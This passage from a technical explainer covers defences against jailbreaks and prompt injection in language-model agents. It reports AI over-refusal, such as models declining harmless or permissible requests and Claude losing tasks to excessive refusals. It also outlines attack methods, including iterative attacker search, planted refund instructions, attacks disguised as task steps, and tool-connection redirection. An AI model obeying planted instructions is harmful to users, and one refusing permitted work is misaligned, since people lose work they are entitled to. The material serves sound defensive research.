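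A language model's outputs are also open-ended, which makes them harder to grade than a classifier's labels, which are either right or wrong. The model can refuse, give half an answer, or do what the attacker asked along with what the user asked. A grader has to decide what counts as failure, and graders make mistakes. One standard benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the response. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found 67 that this rule wrongly counted as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. They instead required nine verdicts from three language models to agree, which produced no errors on the same responses.

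### The counterparts of clean and robust accuracy

The two most important kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a seller on a marketplace could put an instruction to approve a refund in a listing that the marketplace's agent reads.

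The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. When the attacker has several tries, testers usually count a case as a successful attack if any try works. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. For agents, *RAISED* (2026) also defines benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack, the share it completes despite one.

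| Image classifier | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of harmless requests answered | Benign utility |
| Robust accuracy | Share of harmful requests refused | Share of attacked tasks on which the attacker fails |

An agent that does nothing defeats every prompt injection, so a better counterpart of robust accuracy is the share of attacked tasks that the agent completes without also doing what the attacker wanted. In one test of 1,838 attacked tasks, the agent trained by Chen and colleagues completed 74.5%, and attacks succeeded on 140 tasks, or 7.6%. In 75 of those 140, the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's, so it completed about 70.4% of all the tasks safely.

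Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this trade-off during the training of Beam, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection trained a specialised safety version by reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. In relative terms, the share of harmful requests that the model refused or redirected rose by 8.3%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by 10.5%. The training set contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may have contributed to the fall. A later stage that merged several specialised models into one mostly reversed these changes, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising answers by 9.9%. Together, the two stages raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered answers to harmless ones by about 1.6%.

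Increasing model size reduced over-refusal, as it improved clean accuracy in image classifiers. In an early version, Reflection increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by almost half, but performance on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%.

### Training on attack prompts found by search

Researchers have described prompt injection since 2022, and early defences trained models on attacks written from fixed templates. The best-defended open model before 2026, Meta-SecAlign, used this method. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed attacks with a search against the model in training:

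1. The program takes a user's request and some accompanying text, and plants an unrelated request in the text.
2. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the planted request. The model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response carries out the planted request.
3. The attacker model uses the scores and the judge's comments to try again. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the program keeps the best attack.
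4. The program updates the weights so that the model prefers a response to the user's request over a response to the planted one.

They also changed the loss. Let the lead be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the good response, minus the same quantity for the bad response. Meta-SecAlign's loss, a standard one called DPO, is

−log σ(β × (lead − reference lead))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and β is a constant, here 0.1. The reference lead comes from the undefended model. DPO measures it on the attacked text, where the undefended model often prefers the bad response. SecPO, the new loss, measures it on the same text without the attack.

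Suppose the undefended model's lead is +20 without the attack and −10 with it, and training has raised the lead on the attacked text to +20. DPO measures improvement from −10, so the improvement is 30 and training almost stops, because the strength of each update is proportional to σ(−3), or about 0.05. SecPO measures improvement from +20, so the improvement is 0 and the strength is proportional to σ(0), or 0.5, which is about ten times as large.

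The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Neither attack method appeared in training. Ordinary performance is the average score on six benchmarks of instruction-following, science and mathematics.

| Training | Ordinary performance | Attack success, search with 800 tries | Attack success, trained attacker with 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 46.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
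| Fixed attacks, DPO | 47.3% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Searched attacks, DPO | 47.1% | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| Searched attacks, SecPO | 47.5% | 12.3% | 7.0% |

A fixed set of attacks succeeded against the model in the second row only 1.8% of the time. As with image classifiers trained on one-step attacks, good performance against familiar attacks is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts.

Average performance didn't fall, so the defended model does better under the cost formula at almost any attack share. Some individual scores did fall, though. The score for general instruction-following dropped from 24.0% to 19.4% with searched attacks and DPO, but was 23.7% with SecPO. On grade-school mathematics, the SecPO model scored 81.3%, compared with 82.9% for the undefended model.

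The training took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours. With 240 attempts on each of 19,157 examples, it also involved about 4.6 million attacked responses, which a commercial model had to score. At one minute per example, gradient attacks would take about 319 processor-hours for one pass through the same data, only slightly more than the search, although Chen and colleagues rejected them as too slow. A better reason to prefer the search is that gradient attacks tend to produce unreadable text, which a simple filter can catch.

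The team then reused the finished attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on 8 processors. On AgentDojo, a public suite of agent tasks, attack success with 800 tries allowed fell from 81.3% for the undefended model to 8.8%, while benign utility went from 89.7% to 90.7%. The attack test covered only 80 cases, so the true success rate is probably between about 4% and 17%. Reused attacks also seem to be less effective for training than fresh ones. With DPO, they lowered success under the search attack from 93.7% to 60.9%, a much smaller drop than the small model showed with fresh attacks, though SecPO made up most of the difference.

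The defence relies on the software to identify untrusted text for the model. Most attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. These attacks are hard to train against because real documents also contain necessary steps.

Reflection built Beam's first set of safety examples in rounds. In each round, the team trained a model, looked for prompts that made it either help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. The marketplace could do the same with complaints that its agent wrongly declines to handle.

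### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

A developer can perturb the numbers inside the model instead of searching through words. One version perturbs the embeddings. Another, latent adversarial training, perturbs activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Embeddings and activations are both continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the usual loop. The program gives the model a harmful request and searches for a change to the activations that makes it produce the harmful answer. It then keeps that change in place and trains the model to refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical objective:

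min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

Here f is the part of the network before the perturbation δ, and g is the part after it. The harmless response is y and the harmful one is ỹ. The attacker picks δ to make the harmless response less likely and the harmful one more likely, and the weight updates do the opposite. The perturbation had an ℓ2 budget of 6.0 and acted on the embeddings and three of the later layers.

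The method takes little computation. Training used each 16-step search for four weight updates, so an update took about five times as much work as in ordinary fine-tuning. A prompt search with 240 attempts requires generating and judging 240 whole responses before updating the weights on an example. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the work further by training a small set of added parameters instead of the full network.

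The budget for activation changes doesn't translate into a limit on prompts. An activation change of length 6.0 may be one that no prompt could produce, and a successful attack prompt may cause a larger change. A model trained with this budget can therefore become less useful by defending against changes that no prompt could cause, and still be vulnerable to prompts that attackers could write.

Results so far depend on the kind of attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports much better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals or a loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues tried perturbing embeddings to defend against prompt injection and didn't find it effective. This may be because refusing is a single, fairly uniform behaviour, whereas an agent under prompt injection has to continue the user's task while ignoring only part of what it reads. The marketplace should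 therefore try this method against harmful requests from users before relying on it against instructions hidden in listings.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A model trained on a fixed attacker can learn that attacker's habits. In self-play, the attacker is a second model that trains at the same time. Wallace and colleagues ran the following loop at OpenAI:

1. The program picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send out private data.
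2. The attacker tries attacks on the defender, studies the responses and submits its best one.
3. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

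In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders made its attacks more varied, because a trick that worked on one often failed on another. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, so few organisations could repeat it.

The finished attacker, GPT-Red, then produced attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a simulated version of a public hacking contest, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1, which wasn't trained against such an attacker, resisted 5.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-play. Wallace and colleagues also held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks and several kinds of task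 from training. Resistance on these ranged from just over 50% to 89%, which suggests that the defence only partly carries over to new attacks.

They say they measured over-refusal but give no figures for it. Smaller experiments show that it should be reported. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one version of Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of harmless requests after self-play. When both players could reason privately before responding, the figure rose to 93.6% and the model stayed safe. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same change raised the figure only from 94.8% to 96.9%. The experiment also confirmed the danger of training against a fixed attacker, because a defender trained alone quickly became almost perfect against the attacks it was trained on but did poorly on other benchmarks.

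The attacker's strength also matters. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model became more robust when trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size, and its knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed. But self-play doesn't always work. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 method, ARLAS, that also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning but improved security on AgentDojo by only about 1%, even against simple fixed attacks.

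### Ordinary tasks in the laboratories' results

Reflection tested Beam and ten other models on a version of AgentDojo run with the company's own agent software. Each attacked task contained the same message, written to look as if it came from the user. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
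| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

Kimi K3 leads on all three measures, so the most secure model in a comparison needn't be the least useful. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers showed the same pattern, because better training and larger networks can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of security, because the model often fails to complete any task, including the attacker's.

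Adding a short instruction to ignore commands in tool results lowered Beam's attack success from 3.1% to 0.3%. Without an attack, the agent completed one fewer task out of 97. On a second suite of 60 tasks, attack success fell from 3.6% to zero and the agent completed one more task. These tests are too small to show whether the instruction reduces task completion. They also used only one attack, which never adapts, and Meta-SecAlign looked almost perfect in the same kind of test.

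Independent tests suggest that caution makes some commercial models less useful. Chen and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 on AgentDyn, a suite of 60 tasks in which agents must change their plans in response to what they read. Claude completed 42 tasks (70.0%), while GPT-5.5 completed 50 (83.3%) and the much smaller, undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 (71.7%). The team's reading of the records showed that excessive refusals explained a substantial part of Claude's lower score. The version of Qwen trained against prompt injection completed as many tasks as the undefended one, so such training doesn't inevitably cause over-refusal.

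### More computation at the time of use

Developers can let a reasoning model use more computation on each input, so that it works through a problem for longer before answering. OpenAI researchers reported in early 2025 that longer reasoning made models more resistant to many text attacks, in some cases driving attack success toward zero. Longer reasoning helped less against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that altered photos fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and that the most reasoning tested lowered this only to 39%.

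McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps mainly when the model can already make sense of attacked inputs. They tested three models that answer questions about images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. An attacker altered the pixels to make each model produce a chosen sentence. The last two columns give the attacker's loss after 300 steps, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image. A higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

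| Adversarial training | Average score on attacked images | Attacker's loss, no instruction | Attacker's loss, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the most robust model, made no clear difference to the middle one and didn't protect the undefended one. Each result averages only two runs, but a separate experiment with a reasoning model showed a similar pattern. Longer reasoning barely improved that model's robustness until the team adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. After that, longer reasoning helped significantly.

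So reasoning can't replace adversarial training, at least for images. It also adds computation to every input, including the great majority that no attacker has altered, while training happens once. Its effect on harmless requests is less clear. Private reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in the Llama experiment, but Reflection found that Beam's refusal and compliance rates were similar across reasoning levels. The marketplace could give its agent more time to reason only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large refunds.

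### Building a scenario suite

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, built a test suite for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They started with 25 types of attack and specified what the attacker controls, how the attack works and what counts as success. For each type, they wrote one scenario by hand and used a language model to draft four variants in settings such as finance or healthcare. They revised and ran every draft, and kept a scenario only if the record of the run showed that the intended attack had taken place.

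The result was 125 scenarios. For ten types of attack, a program checks the record for a particular event, such as a forbidden tool call. For the other fifteen, a language model judges the outcome. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models with the same tools, agent software and limits. The attack success rate averaged 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

Some of the attacks never appear in the text the model reads. One redirects the network connection between the agent and its tools, and it worked against all nine models. Adversarial training can't prevent such an attack, so a developer should report it separately and fix the surrounding software. The main COPEX score counts only attack success, which is reasonable because an agent can complete its task and still obey an attacker. But a developer who trained a model only to lower this score could end up with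 an agent that refuses ordinary work.

For Beam, Reflection hired an outside company, Gray Swan, to run a stronger test. Gray Swan collected 85 records of real work by coding agents and personal assistants, and picked places in them where an outsider could plausibly have planted text. Its automated attacker then made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most of the prompt-injection scenarios.

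As with the photo filter, an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. At a 0.5% chance per try, 200 independent tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Beam's 3.1% attack success rate was measured with a single fixed message, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. A report should give both the success rate per try and the share of scenarios that the attacker eventually breaks, because the marketplace can limit the number of tries.

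Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones test whether a model still answers when it should, which is the other side of the trade-off with robustness. Reflection's own test suite covers 15 kinds of harm, with 100 human-written conversations for each, and sorts requests into four levels.

| Level of request | Correct response | Beam's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
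| Sensitive but permissible | Answer, with care if needed | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an innocent-looking purpose | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

The errors are concentrated in the middle levels, where the wording helps least. A sample of everyday requests would have missed most of these errors. On 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users, Beam refused or redirected only 3.4%, and all 13 models tested answered between 93.6% and 96.5%. Beam would appear to have almost no over-refusal if it were judged on that sample alone, but it failed to answer nearly three in ten of the sensitive but permissible requests.

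Three people classified 600 responses, and the automated judge's labels matched the majority's 91.5% of the time. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore come from how the judge labels responses as much as from how the models behave.

An agent needs different look-alikes, because harmless documents often contain instructions. A coat listing includes an instruction to wash it at 30 degrees, and a buyer may forward a scam message to ask whether it is genuine. Chen and colleagues distinguish ignoring planted text from treating it as information, and they trained mainly for ignoring it. The marketplace's agent also needs to treat instructions as information to summarise the washing advice or examine the scam. It must also act on facts it reads, for example by refunding a buyer when the delivery record shows that a parcel never arrived.

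The marketplace can build these cases in pairs. One complaint contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and its partner uses similar wording but describes a refund that the buyer is owed. The agent passes a pair only if it rejects the first refund and pays the second. An agent that never pays refunds would fail every pair, and so would one that follows any instruction to pay.
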